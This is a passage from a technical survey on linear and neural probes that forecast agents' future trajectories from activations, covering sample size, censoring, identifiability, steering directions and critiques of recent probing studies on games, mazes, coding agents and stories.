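independent ones. Suppose that an agent takes independent random steps to the left or right, and that the activation hardly changes during the episode. Ten-step displacements that start j steps apart have 10 − j steps in common, so ρⱼ = 1 − j/10 and the denominator is 10. A thousand windows are then worth only 100 for predicting ten steps ahead, but still 1,000 for one step ahead. If the correlation between activations halves with every step, ρⱼ shrinks to (1 − j/10)/2ʲ, and the thousand windows are worth about 385 for the ten-step prediction.

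One can fit a probe, multiply its held-out errors by the activations and estimate the correlations from these products. It is hard to decide where to stop the sum, because the estimated correlations at long distances are mostly sampling noise. *Statistical inference for the slope parameter in functional linear regression* (Kutta, Dierickx and Dette, 2021) discusses this problem for regression on a series of dependent curves. Its solution is self-normalization, which means recomputing an estimate on growing portions of the series and using the estimate's fluctuations to measure its uncertainty, so there is no cut-off to choose.

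If the dataset has many separate episodes, a simpler way to estimate the effective sample size is to refit the probe many times on random resamples of whole episodes, then again on resamples of individual windows, and compare the variance of the predictions. If resampling whole episodes gives four times the variance of resampling windows, the effective sample size is about a quarter of the number of windows.

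Episodes from the same task can also be correlated, in which case one should resample tasks. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) train probes to predict properties of a coding agent's program some steps ahead, such as whether it will pass its tests. For one model and benchmark, they have 7.5 million activations from only 500 tasks, about 15,000 per task. If the noise products of any two examples from the same task had a correlation of 0.01, the 7.5 million activations would be equivalent to about 50,000 independent examples. Silva and colleagues hold out whole tasks, but error bars on the test score would still need to treat the task as the unit.

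### Episodes that end early

Some episodes end before the time the probe is meant to predict. A probe trained only on the longer episodes learns the average path among agents whose episodes last, rather than among all agents. Suppose half of the agents that turn left at the fork leave through a door at second 8. At h₁ = 0, two thirds of the complete ten-second recordings then show a right turn, so the probe predicts an end point a third of a metre to the right instead of 0, however much data it is trained on.

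Using every episode for as long as it lasts is better before second 8, when the predicted path stays at 0. At second 8, however, the path jumps a third of a metre to the right, even though no agent moves at that moment, because the group of agents in the average changes.

The right remedy depends on why the recording ended:

- If the quantity still has a meaning after the end, one can carry the last value forward. A robot that has finished its task stays where it is, for example.
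- If ending is itself part of the behaviour, it can be a second target. Let a(t) be 1 while the episode is running and 0 afterwards. One probe predicts a(t) and another predicts a(t)y(t), which counts as 0 after the end. Every episode then has a value at every time, and the ratio of the two predictions estimates the average position among agents still present.
- If the recording failed but the agent carried on, one can weight each remaining example by one over its probability of remaining. At the fork, each remaining left turn would count twice. This requires knowing the probabilities, and no weight can help if every left turn is missing.

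For their look-ahead experiments, Silva and colleagues keep only runs of at least 50 steps, which leaves 12,183 of 22,714 runs. They also exclude the last 50 steps of each run as starting points. Every look-ahead from 0 to 50 steps therefore uses the same activations, so a fall in accuracy cannot come from a change in the sample. But the results describe only the earlier parts of longer runs. They also cite earlier work that found failed runs tend to be longer, so the filter may over-represent failures.

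Filtering the runs seems to affect the scores. With one model and benchmark, probes for whether the current program is correct had an AUC of 0.73 on all runs and about 0.77 on the filtered ones. (AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one.) Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to the change of test set. One could instead carry the final program's label forward, since the program still exists after the agent stops. That would keep all the runs, but for activations near the end of a run, the probe would be predicting the final outcome at every long look-ahead.

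### The same route at different speeds

Agents can follow the same route at different speeds. Suppose every agent takes two seconds to turn right, but half start at second 4 and half at second 6. If the start time can't be predicted from the activation, the conditional mean is a single turn from second 4 to second 8, at half the real speed.

One solution is to split each trajectory into a route and a schedule:

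y(t) = g(u(t)),

where u(t) is the agent's progress at time t, from 0 to 1, and g(u) is its position at that stage. Progress can be the share of the total distance covered, or it can come from landmarks such as the start and end of the turn, with time stretched evenly between them. The researcher then trains one probe for g and another for u. In the example, the first recovers the turn exactly, and the second shows that its timing is uncertain.

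Software can also align the paths by stretching or squeezing time on each one until it matches a template as closely as possible. Too much stretching or squeezing removes real differences between paths. For example, an agent that stops for three seconds before the turn may be hesitating, and squeezing out the pause hides this. Penalizing extreme changes to the timing helps, as does keeping the schedule as a target.

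The alignment must not give the probe information that it won't have when it is used. If a researcher stretches the predicted path to fit the recorded one before measuring the error, the score reflects only the accuracy of the route, not its timing. Choosing activations by their distance from a later event, such as "two seconds before the turn", is also risky, because an overseer won't know in advance when the turn will come.

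The choice of clock raises the same issue for language model agents, where look-ahead can be measured in tokens, steps or edits. Silva and colleagues count steps, but their runs have a median of 52 steps and only two edits, so the program several steps ahead is often the same as the current one. Counting edits would separate predicting a change from recognizing the current program, but predicting the time until the next edit would then need a separate probe.

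## Which parts of the fitted map are identifiable?

A probe can forecast trajectories well even if its coefficient functions are almost arbitrary. Forecasts depend only on what the map B does to activations that occur, and many maps can give the same outputs for those activations.

### Null directions

As the first section explained, the least-squares map solves C_yh = BC, where C is the covariance operator of the activations and C_yh their cross-covariance with the trajectories. This is called the normal equation. A part of B is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, however many examples one collects. Suppose activations do not vary at all along some direction v, so that Cv = 0. Then for any trajectory f,

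(B + fvᵀ)C = BC,

so B + fvᵀ solves the same equation and has the same expected error. Mollenhauer and colleagues prove that B is unique exactly when activations vary in every direction. Otherwise one can change it freely along the null directions, and no other change preserves the error. Recording more of each trajectory does not help, because C involves only the activations.

Layer normalization, a step in many transformers, creates a null direction. It subtracts the average from a vector's entries, divides by their spread, and then rescales and shifts each entry by fixed amounts, so one weighted sum of the resulting entries is the same for every input. If a dataset has fewer examples than the vector has entries, there are further null directions, but more data can remove those.

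Ridge regression sets B to zero along null directions because any other value would increase the penalty. The zero is therefore a convention and isn't evidence that the network ignores those directions.

### Identified but unstable

When the inputs are curves, C has no bounded inverse, for the reason given in the first section, so variation in every direction does not guarantee that a map of finite size exists. Such a map exists only if the sum of ‖bᵢ‖² is finite, where the coefficient function bᵢ is the cross-covariance along axis i divided by the variance μᵢ.

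*Functional linear regression via canonical analysis* (He, Müller and colleagues, 2010) gives an example that fails this condition. Input axis i has variance 1/i², and its covariance with output axis j is 1/((i+1)²(j+1)²). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the coefficient i²/((i+1)²(j+1)²), which approaches 1/(j+1)² rather than zero as i grows. The squared coefficients therefore sum to infinity, and no solution exists. The best forecasts are still well defined, because their variance weights each squared coefficient by 1/i², and that weighted sum is finite.

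If a solution exists and no variance is zero, B is identifiable from the data, but as Kutta and colleagues explain, the inverse amplifies the noise in the estimated cross-covariance. A finite activation vector with a long tail of tiny variances has nearly the same problem. The worked case in the section on sample size has 4,096 entries, variances that fall as i⁻², 100,000 examples and a total noise variance V of 4.67. Without a penalty, the squared error of bᵢ is about V/(nμᵢ), which is 0.00005 on the first axis and about 780 on the last. For comparison, the right-turn path r(t) has a squared length of 4.67.

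In a forecast, the error in bᵢ counts in proportion to μᵢ, which cancels the division by μᵢ. Every axis then contributes the same 0.00005, for the total of 0.19 found earlier. The squared error of the map itself, ‖B̂ − B‖², is about 1.1 million. Reducing it to 4.67, the squared size of the true map at the fork, would take about 23 billion examples.

A penalty of λ = 10⁻⁴ keeps the noise in each bᵢ below V/(4nλ), or 0.12, but adds the bias described earlier.

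Variances in a real model can differ by more than the first few hundred variances do in the worked case. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) examine layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 4,096 numbers per activation. The variance is 25,570 along the top principal component, but only 0.021 along the direction that an unpenalised probe uses to predict people's birth years.

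### Forecasting against recovering the map

The two kinds of error also fall at different rates. For forecasts, the squared error is of order λ^β + λ^(−p)/n, with smoothness β and spectral decay p. The error in the map lacks the factor μᵢ. Since the axes that matter most have variances near λ, this divides both terms by about λ:

λ^(β−1) + λ^(−p−1)/n.

The best λ is still proportional to n^(−1/(β+p)). The squared error is then of order n^(−(β−1)/(β+p)) for the map and n^(−β/(β+p)) for forecasts. Meunier and colleagues prove both rates as upper bounds for spectral filters with outputs in any separable Hilbert space, but they state a matching lower bound only for forecasts.

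With p = 1/2, a tenfold cut in squared error takes the following increases in data:

| Smoothness | Forecasts | Map |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 32 times | no guaranteed rate |
| β = 1.5 | 22 times | 10,000 times |
| β = 2 | 18 times | 316 times |
| β = 4 | 13 times | 32 times |

The last row requires gradient descent or principal component regression, because ridge regression saturates at β = 2. At β = 1 the map has a finite size, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any speed of recovery. A high held-out score is therefore weak evidence about B, and interpreting the coefficients may require far more data than forecasting does.

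### Reading and steering with a probe's direction

Researchers often interpret a probe's weight vector as the direction in which a network represents something. Some also add a multiple of this vector to the activation to change the network's behaviour, which is called steering. For a trajectory probe, each numerical summary ⟨g, y⟩, such as the agent's final position, has its own weight vector w. The entries of w are the inner products of g with the coefficient functions, so errors in those functions carry over to w.

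Emneby and colleagues tested such vectors for the belief state in the small transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on a three-state hidden Markov process, and for birth year in Llama-2-7B. In the Llama test, they took the activation for one person's name and replaced its component along the probe's direction with the component from another person's. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move towards the second person's decade of birth. As a reference, they also trained a direction on the results of such interventions.

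| Network and probe | Decoding error | Error after intervention | Angle to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, no penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Llama-2-7B, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |

The unpenalised probes decoded best on the data used to fit them, but interventions along their directions had almost no effect. In Llama, intervening along the unpenalised probe's direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The reference direction reduced the error to 6.4, and the ridge probe did almost as well.

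For Llama, the problem would have shown up on held-out data, where the unpenalised probe's decoding error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. Much of the probe's weight was probably fitted to noise, since the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero for 3,976 of the 4,096 principal components. In the small transformer, however, the unpenalised probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences, so choosing λ by held-out error would have favoured the direction that has no effect.

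In the small transformer, 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Its standard deviation, about 10⁻⁹, is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit numbers near 1. This is a null direction for practical purposes, and software that treated such tiny variances as zero would have dropped it. Emneby and colleagues also chose the ridge penalty by its success in the interventions, so the good result doesn't extend to penalties chosen in the usual way. They stress that their theory explains why unpenalised probes fail but does not prove that ridge regression finds the directions a network uses.

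One can also take a probe's direction from the pattern Cw instead of the weights w. The weights show how to read the summary from an activation, and the pattern shows how activations tend to change with the summary. By the normal equation, Cw is the covariance between the activation and the summary, so one can estimate it without dividing by any small variance, and the estimate's squared error falls as 1/n. As λ grows, a ridge probe's direction turns from the unpenalised weights towards this pattern.

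For a yes-or-no target, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions along a similar path, from a covariance-adjusted probe to the mean difference. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three language models and adjusted the steering strength so that every direction had the same side effect on unrelated text. In all six combinations of model and target, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing. The same held in 59 of 60 combinations when they varied the layer. The exact best point for steering, however, changed with the layer and the texts.

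A pattern still reflects correlation, so it too needs an intervention to show that the network uses that direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a direction that predicts its label significantly better than chance, but removing it has no effect on behaviour. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), probes restricted to directions with a large effect on later layers steered the network much better than ordinary probes, while median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of the ordinary probes' disadvantage in steering therefore came from directions that added little to decoding.

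Steering has its own null directions, along which activations may vary without affecting later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that adding such a direction to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged, to a first approximation, so the vector cannot be identified from behaviour. Their experiments are less convincing than this argument. They estimate the number of null directions from the covariance of activations, which measures how much activations vary, not how much that variation affects the output. In one test, two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had nearly the same effect, but this could also mean that neither changed the output much.

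### Two probes that agree until the data change

Suppose two activation entries matter at the fork. As before, h₁ gives the side the agent leans towards. The second entry, h₂, gives the side with a lit sign. Both are 0.5 for right and −0.5 for left. In the training mazes, the lit sign is always on the side the agent leans towards, so h₂ = h₁.

A probe that predicts h₁r(t) and one that predicts h₂r(t) give identical forecasts in every training maze and every held-out maze of the same kind, because the activations never vary along the direction in which h₁ rises and h₂ falls. A ridge probe with a very small penalty splits the weight equally between h₁ and h₂ and predicts ½(h₁ + h₂)r(t).

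Now suppose that someone places the signs at random. When h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = −0.5, the probe that uses h₁ predicts an end point half a metre to the right, and the probe that uses h₂ predicts one half a metre to the left. The ridge probe predicts the centre. The table gives the average squared distance from the conditional mean in the new mazes:

| Probe | Training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
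| Uses h₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Uses h₂ | 0 | 2.33 |
| Ridge, small penalty | 0 | 0.58 |
| Always predicts the middle path | 1.17 | 1.17 |

After the shift, the probe that uses h₂ predicts worse than one that ignores the activation. No amount of the original data would have shown which probe to trust. The ridge probe reduces the error but still underestimates or misses the effect of h₁.

If the sign had been on the other side in one training rollout in 2,000, B would be barely identifiable. Using h₂ alone would raise the average squared error by 0.0023, against noise of 3.5. Estimating the weight on h₁ with a standard error of 0.25 would take about 24,000 rollouts, because only about 12 of them would separate the two entries. Adding 200 rollouts with the sign deliberately placed on the other side would reduce the standard error to 0.06. Separately varying features that normally occur together is therefore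 far more efficient than collecting more of the same data.

### Summaries of the map that are easy to estimate

Even when B as a whole is out of reach, some questions about it have accurate answers. Consider Ba, the change in the predicted trajectory when the activation moves by a vector a with coordinates aᵢ along the uncorrelated axes. Without a penalty, the squared error of this estimate is about

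(V/n) Σ aᵢ²/μᵢ.

So the response to a is easy to estimate if a mostly follows directions in which activations vary a lot. In the worked case with 100,000 examples, the errors are:

| Change in the activation | Σ aᵢ²/μᵢ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One unit along the 2nd axis | 4 | 0.0002 |
| A vector like a typical activation | 4,096 | 0.19 |
| One unit in a single entry | 5.6 million | 260 |

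The last row assumes that the entry is spread evenly over all axes. Its coefficient function is then mostly noise, so a list of the entries with the largest weights means very little. One can interpret the response to a change along a high-variance axis, including the response's shape over time.

*Adaptive estimation of linear functionals in functional linear models* (Johannes and Schenk, 2011) gives the corresponding theory for infinitely many axes and a single output number. The best possible squared error falls as 1/n if the sum of aᵢ²/μᵢ is finite, and more slowly otherwise. With variances of i⁻² and β = 2, cutting the squared error tenfold takes ten times as much data if aᵢ falls as i⁻², about 22 times as much if aᵢ falls as 1/i, and 10,000 times as much if aᵢ does not fall at all. The paper also gives a way to choose the amount of regularization from the data, which increases the squared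 error by at most a logarithmic factor in these cases.

Researchers can use the same sum as a check before they apply a probe to new data or interpret the response to a steering vector. With a ridge penalty, the sum becomes aᵀ(Ĉ + λI)⁻¹a, and its average over ordinary activations is the effective dimension. A value much larger than this average means that a lies mostly along directions the training data hardly cover. In the two-feature example, with the sign on the other side once in 2,000 rollouts and no penalty, the value is 1 when h₁ and h₂ agree and 2,000 when they disagree.

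One can also estimate how far B is from a hypothesized map B₀ without estimating B well. Kutta and colleagues prove, under smoothness conditions, that an estimate of the squared distance ‖B − B₀‖² has an error of order 1/√n, although the estimate of B converges more slowly. They extend the method to comparisons between two datasets, so a researcher could use it to test whether a probe's map differs between two sets of tasks by more than a chosen amount, even with too little data to tell which coefficients changed.

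### The Spectral Identifiability Principle

*Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (Huang, 2025) proposes a stability check for probes with a yes-or-no target, using only the spectrum of the activations. The check starts from the matrix Γ = E[hhᵀ], without subtracting the mean activation, and keeps the k directions with the largest eigenvalues. The gap is the difference between the kth and (k+1)th eigenvalues. To get the estimation error Δ, a user splits the data in two, computes the matrix on each half, and takes half the size of the difference between the two matrices. The probe passes if Δ is smaller than the gap.

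Huang is right that a wide gap keeps sampling error from rotating the top k directions very far. Huang bounds the sine of the angle between the true and estimated subspaces by Δ/gap, but the standard bound has an extra factor of 2, and the inequality can fail without it. With true eigenvalues of 1 and 0, an error Δ slightly above 0.5 can turn the top direction by 45 degrees. The sine of that angle is 0.71, which is larger than Δ/gap. Doubling Δ before comparing it with the gap would correct this.

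A more serious problem is that Γ does not depend on the labels, even though Huang describes its top directions as relevant to the task. The check therefore gives the same result whether the target is the agent's next turn or a coin flip. The top directions may also be unrelated to the target. In Emneby and colleagues' Llama experiment, the best ridge direction for birth year had a variance of 3.83 and little overlap with the top principal component, whose variance was about 6,700 times larger.

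The check can also reject probes that forecast well. In the worked case, the gap after the 10th axis is 0.0017. With 100,000 examples and Gaussian activations, the estimate of the largest variance alone has a standard error of 0.0045, so the check would usually fail at k = 10. Passing at k = 100, where the gap is about 0.000002, would take roughly 500 billion examples. But with only 100,000 examples, a ridge probe with λ = 10⁻⁴ uses about 100 directions and has a forecast variance of at most about 0.008. Ridge regression does not require a gap, because it reduces the weight on successive axes gradually. Huang acknowledges that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and tests it only on synthetic data with Gaussian or heavy-tailed distributions.

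A more informative check is to fit the probe separately on two halves of the data and compare both the forecasts and the weight vectors. In the worked case without a penalty, the forecasts would nearly agree while the weights differed widely. But agreement between the weights shows only that the fitting procedure is stable. In the two-feature example where h₂ always equals h₁, ridge regression would split the weight equally between the features on both halves of the data, even though the data cannot determine the split.

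## What have probes for future trajectories found?

Probes have found some information about the future in most of the networks tested, but their accuracy usually falls quickly as the look-ahead grows. Only one study in this section decodes a whole trajectory at once. The others predict one label per look-ahead or a single summary of the future. The choice of baseline also matters a lot, because a probe can easily beat random guessing when actions tend to repeat or when the text so far makes the future easy to guess.

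### From board games to language models

Future Lens (2023), by Pal and colleagues, was an early attempt to look several steps ahead in a language model. According to He and Jiralerspong, it predicts later tokens and activations from earlier activations. Silva and colleagues summarize two 2024 studies of networks that play games. Jenner and colleagues found that a chess-playing network represents the best moves for later in the game. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, encodes its planned actions up to about 50 steps ahead.

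In 2025, Bush and colleagues probed a Sokoban agent for its future actions and states. Du and Chung (2026) report in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* that the probes revealed plans that the agent refines step by step and builds both forwards and backwards. Du and Chung gave groups of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question, but not the results. The groups recovered 76% of the main findings on average and did best on the probing results, though they missed that the network plans in both directions.

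*Chameleon* (2026) trains a small decoder on a robot controller's internal state around moments of choice, for example between a cup and a plate. The decoder predicts a single label, either the later choice or the next subgoal. It reached a set accuracy 17 time steps earlier in one case, and 10 in another, than it did with a version of the controller that lacked one training component. However, the future labels were also training targets for the controller, so it had learned to hold this information. Networks trained without such labels are a better test of whether foresight develops by itself.

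### A ten-step plan from one set of activations

Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a complete text map of a square grid and asked it to reach a goal one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 cells wide and ranged from open floors to mazes without loops. For each episode, the researchers stored three activations just before the model began to reason and three more just before it gave its first move.

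Arghal and colleagues' transformer decoder outputs all ten moves at once. It first compresses each of the three activations to 1,024 numbers. Each of its ten output slots then reads all three compressed activations and gives a probability for each direction. They used 3,000 trajectories for training, 600 for tuning and 300 for testing. The score is the share of test episodes in which the first N predicted moves all match the agent's actual moves.

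A decoder with two transformer layers did best overall. It predicted the first move correctly in 66.5% of episodes from activations after reasoning, and in 41.5% from activations before reasoning. The activations after reasoning gave better results for sequences of up to four moves, while those before reasoning gave better results for five or more. From the activations before reasoning, the decoder got five moves in a row right in 7.3% of episodes, six in 5.0%, and seven in 3.8%.

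Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the broad route towards the next action. The evidence for a shift away from the broad route is weak. If all 300 test episodes count, 7.3% is 22 episodes, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the crossover at five moves could easily shift in a larger test.

The decoder may also work out a route by itself. To check this, Arghal and colleagues varied its size, reasoning that a larger decoder should do better if it were solving the maze. Four-layer decoders did not consistently beat two-layer ones. This is a weak control, because a larger decoder may overfit on only 3,000 training examples.

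Another experiment in the same study makes the alternative more plausible. A neural probe on the activations before reasoning recovered the type of each map cell about 70% of the time, and its top predictions for the positions of the agent and goal were less than two cells off on average. From these rough positions, a decoder could estimate the general direction of the goal and predict a route, even if the network had not chosen one.

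Arghal and colleagues also computed the best moves on these decoded maps. The agent's actual move was among them 82.5% of the time on average. Several moves can be equally good, and matching any of them counts, so this score isn't directly comparable with the 41.5% above. But it shows that a decoded map can help predict the agent's behaviour without a decoded plan.

### When moves repeat

Arghal and colleagues use random guessing among four directions as a baseline, which gets N moves right with probability 0.25^N. For five moves this is 0.1%, and 7.3% is about 75 times higher. This baseline is easy to beat because successive moves are not independent. An agent in a corridor keeps going the same way until the corridor bends, and on an open floor a shortest route uses at most two of the four directions.

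Suppose that each move repeats the previous one with probability 2/3. The table compares some simple guesses with the decoder.

| Prediction | First move | First five moves |
|---|---|---|
| A new random direction at each step | 25% | 0.1% |
| One random direction, repeated | 25% | 4.9% |
| One of the two directions towards the goal, repeated | 50% | 9.9% |
| Decoder, before reasoning | 41.5% | 7.3% |

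The third row assumes an open floor with the goal diagonally ahead. If moves repeat about three times out of four, even the second guess would score 7.9% without access to the network. So 0.25^N is not a fair baseline for more than one move.

The real repeat rate may be lower than 2/3. After reasoning, the decoder got 66.5% of first moves right but no more than 7.3% of five-move sequences. If moves repeated often, it could have scored higher on sequences by repeating its first move. Taken at face value, these scores imply a repeat rate below about 58%. At that rate, a decoder that got 41.5% of first moves right and repeated them would get at most 4.6% of five-move sequences right. The decoder's 7.3% is higher, but by less than two standard errors.

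Plan length is a further problem because the recorded plans average 4.93 steps, so many end before the fifth move. If an empty slot counts as a match, a decoder can score higher by predicting when the episode ends. If only plans that reach the fifth move count, the test set is smaller than 300. The decoder predicted the exact length in 16% of episodes before reasoning and 19% after, with a median error of one step. A constant guess of five steps would be a useful baseline for these figures.

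In another respect, exact matching probably underestimates what the activations contain, because open grids have many equally short routes. Suppose an agent goes right and then down half the time, and down and then right the other half. Each direction has a probability of one half at both steps, so a decoder that picks the most likely move at each step may output right and right, which the agent never does. This is a discrete version of the path down the middle.

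A better baseline would be the most common five-move sequence in the training data, or the most common continuation of the correct first move. Another would be the same decoder trained on the coordinates of the agent and the goal instead of the activations. A program that computed shortest routes from the map in the prompt would be much harder to beat. The agent's moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest, so the program would predict them well wherever there is a single shortest route.

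### Whether code will pass its tests

Silva and colleagues' study, from July 2026, predicts one label per look-ahead. Its coding agents use two language models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to work on real software from the benchmarks SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. After every edit, Silva and colleagues recorded four yes-or-no properties of the program:

- whether it parses or compiles
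- whether it passes the benchmark's test suite
- whether it fails fewer tests than at the start
- whether it fails a test that it passed at the start

They fitted a separate linear probe (logistic regression, for yes-or-no targets) for each combination of property, layer and look-ahead from 0 to 50 steps. The best probes for whether the current program passes all tests had an AUC of 0.83 with Qwen and 0.73 with Laguna, where 0.5 is chance. Middle layers usually gave the best results. Whether the code parses was hard to predict on SWE-Bench-Verified, where more than 92% of the programs parse.

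The main look-ahead results are for Laguna. These are the approximate AUCs for passing all tests:

| Look-ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 steps | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 steps | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents represent programs they have not yet written, up to about 25 steps ahead. The AUC is still above chance at that point, but it stops falling steeply. As a control, they trained the current-program probes on shuffled labels and got an AUC of 0.50. This shows that the score on the real labels did not come from noise, but it does not rule out two simpler explanations.

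The first is persistence: with so few edits per run, the label 25 steps ahead is often just the current one. Imagine a probe that reads only the current label. Suppose that the label survives for k steps in a share s of cases, and that in the other cases a new label appears at random with the same overall frequencies. Then

AUC(k) − ½ = s(AUC(0) − ½).

To explain the scores at 25 steps, s would have to be 19% on SWE-Bench-Verified and 47% on SWE-Bench-Pro. Laguna averaged 2.9 edits per run on the first benchmark and 5.3 on the second. If these edits fell at random times in a run of typical length, about 27% of 25-step windows on SWE-Bench-Verified would contain no edit, which is more than the 19% needed to explain the whole score.

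On SWE-Bench-Pro, only about 9% of windows would contain no edit, so labels would also have to stay the same through many edits. This is quite likely, since a program can fail its tests through several edits before the last one fixes it. But SWE-Bench-Pro has more edits and still keeps more of its signal, which suggests something else contributes.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

The other explanation is task difficulty. If the activations encode how hard a task is, a probe can use that to predict failure at any look-ahead, even if they don't represent any future edit. Difficulty doesn't change during a run, so it would produce the kind of plateau seen between 25 and 50 steps. Holding out whole tasks, as Silva and colleagues do, doesn't stop a probe from learning what hard tasks have in common.

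*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for a related target, whether a run will eventually fail. For example, an agent in their data solved one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt the failure rate of its task has an AUC of 0.90 across all 20 attempts, but 0.50 within either task, because it gives all ten attempts at that task the same score.

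AUC compares every failed run with every successful one, and in a large dataset almost all of these pairs come from different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' data include Silva and colleagues' runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. For Laguna, only about 0.07% of the pairs compare two attempts at the same task. Its ten attempts included both successes and failures on 203 tasks, so the other 297 have no such pairs.

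When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts at the same task by the same model, early predictors had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.55. Probes on activations were also weak early in a run, but the signal grew stronger later and was clearer for weaker agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also cite Ge and colleagues, who predicted success on held-out SWE-Bench-Verified tasks before any run had started, with an AUC of 0.84 using several features of the task and 0.79 using the problem statement alone. Both figures are higher than the 0.77 that Silva and colleagues' probe reached for the current program, but the agents and targets differ, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

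Silva and colleagues' look-ahead result could still reflect some real foresight. One way to check would be to use only activations from moments when the program fails its tests, and see whether a probe can predict which programs within each task will pass 25 steps later. The probe could not rely on the current test result persisting, because all the programs are failing, or on differences in task difficulty, because it would compare programs only within the same task.

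### The next events in a story

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares its probes with predictors that are given only the text. The network computes its activations from that text, so they can't contain more information about the future than the text does. A probe that beats a text-based predictor therefore shows that the network has already done some computation useful for the prediction, which the text-based predictor would have to do itself.

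They had four open language models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each, from the prompt "Write a long story". GPT-6 Sol then marked 23,355 main events in total and labelled each one as a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world, with more than one label allowed. In a check on 30 stories, at least two of the three human annotators accepted 92% of the events.

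At the end of each event, separate linear probes predict the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. The look-ahead is thus measured in events, about 12 of which make up a story. The score is average precision, which is high when a probe ranks the true cases first. A constant guess scores the share of true cases. Averaged over the three labels, the results for the next event were:

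| Model | Average precision | Gain over constant guess | Gain over best text predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Qwen | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Gemma | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Mistral | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

How far ahead the probes appear to predict depends on the baseline. They did significantly better than a constant guess for at least four events ahead in every model, but significantly better than the text predictors only for the next event.

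The text predictors were also linear probes, but on embeddings from gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers. One version embedded the whole story so far, and the other averaged the embeddings of its parts. Jung and colleagues point out that their result applies only to these predictors. For three of the four models, an embedding of only the recent text predicted the next event better than either version, though not as well as the activations. A stronger text predictor could shrink the activations' advantage further. At long look-aheads, only 5 to 12 test stories remain, too few to determine where the information runs out.

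### The average activation of an answer

The highest scores come from a November 2026 study by He and Jiralerspong, who predicted only a summary, the average activation over an answer. Both this target and the input prompt activations come from layer 18 of Qwen3.5-9B, where each activation has 4,096 numbers. They trained on 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations (the LMSYS dataset), with four sampled answers for each. On 3,000 held-out prompts, ridge regression reached an R² of 0.784 and the best neural network reached 0.881.

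He and Jiralerspong then tested the same models, without retraining, on two other sets of prompts. WeirdChat collects prompts that lead to unexpected behaviour, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Probe and input | LMSYS | WeirdChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, last prompt token | 0.784 | 0.610 | 0.500 |
| Neural network, last prompt token | 0.842 | 0.664 | 0.538 |
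| Neural network, whole prompt | 0.881 | 0.759 | 0.718 |

Linearity explains only part of the gap between ridge regression and the best network. On LMSYS, replacing the linear map with a neural network adds 0.058, and using the whole prompt adds another 0.039. On IFEval, the network adds 0.039 and the whole prompt adds 0.180. One likely reason is that the last token's activation holds less of the detailed instructions in these prompts.

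With few training prompts, ridge regression did better than the neural models, but it then levelled off while they continued to improve. The theory of sample size explains the plateau. With 500,000 examples and 4,096 inputs, the variance of even an unpenalised linear probe is only about 0.8% of the total noise variance. More prompts could hardly help a linear probe, and most of what it misses is nonlinear, absent from the last token or truly unpredictable.

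R² can drop between datasets even when the forecasts are no less accurate, because it compares the error with how much the answers in that dataset differ from each other. He and Jiralerspong also checked how often a predicted average was closer to the real average for its own prompt than to the real average for any other prompt in the dataset. A version of the network given a condensed form of the prompt succeeded for 53% of the 2,660 WeirdChat prompts and 95% of the 541 IFEval prompts, although its R² was lower on IFEval (0.68 against 0.73). The forecasts are thus specific to the prompt even where R² is modest.

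However, the target is the mean of y(k) over all k, where y(k) is the activation at the kth token of the answer, and this mean is not a trajectory. An answer that gives a warning and then instructions could have nearly the same mean as one that gives them in the opposite order. Averaging also makes the task easier, because it removes much of the variation between tokens and keeps properties that last through the answer, such as its topic, its language or whether it is code. Much of this is clear from the prompt. He and Jiralerspong do not report a text-only baseline, but using a different language model's activations as inputs worked almost as well, as the next section discusses.

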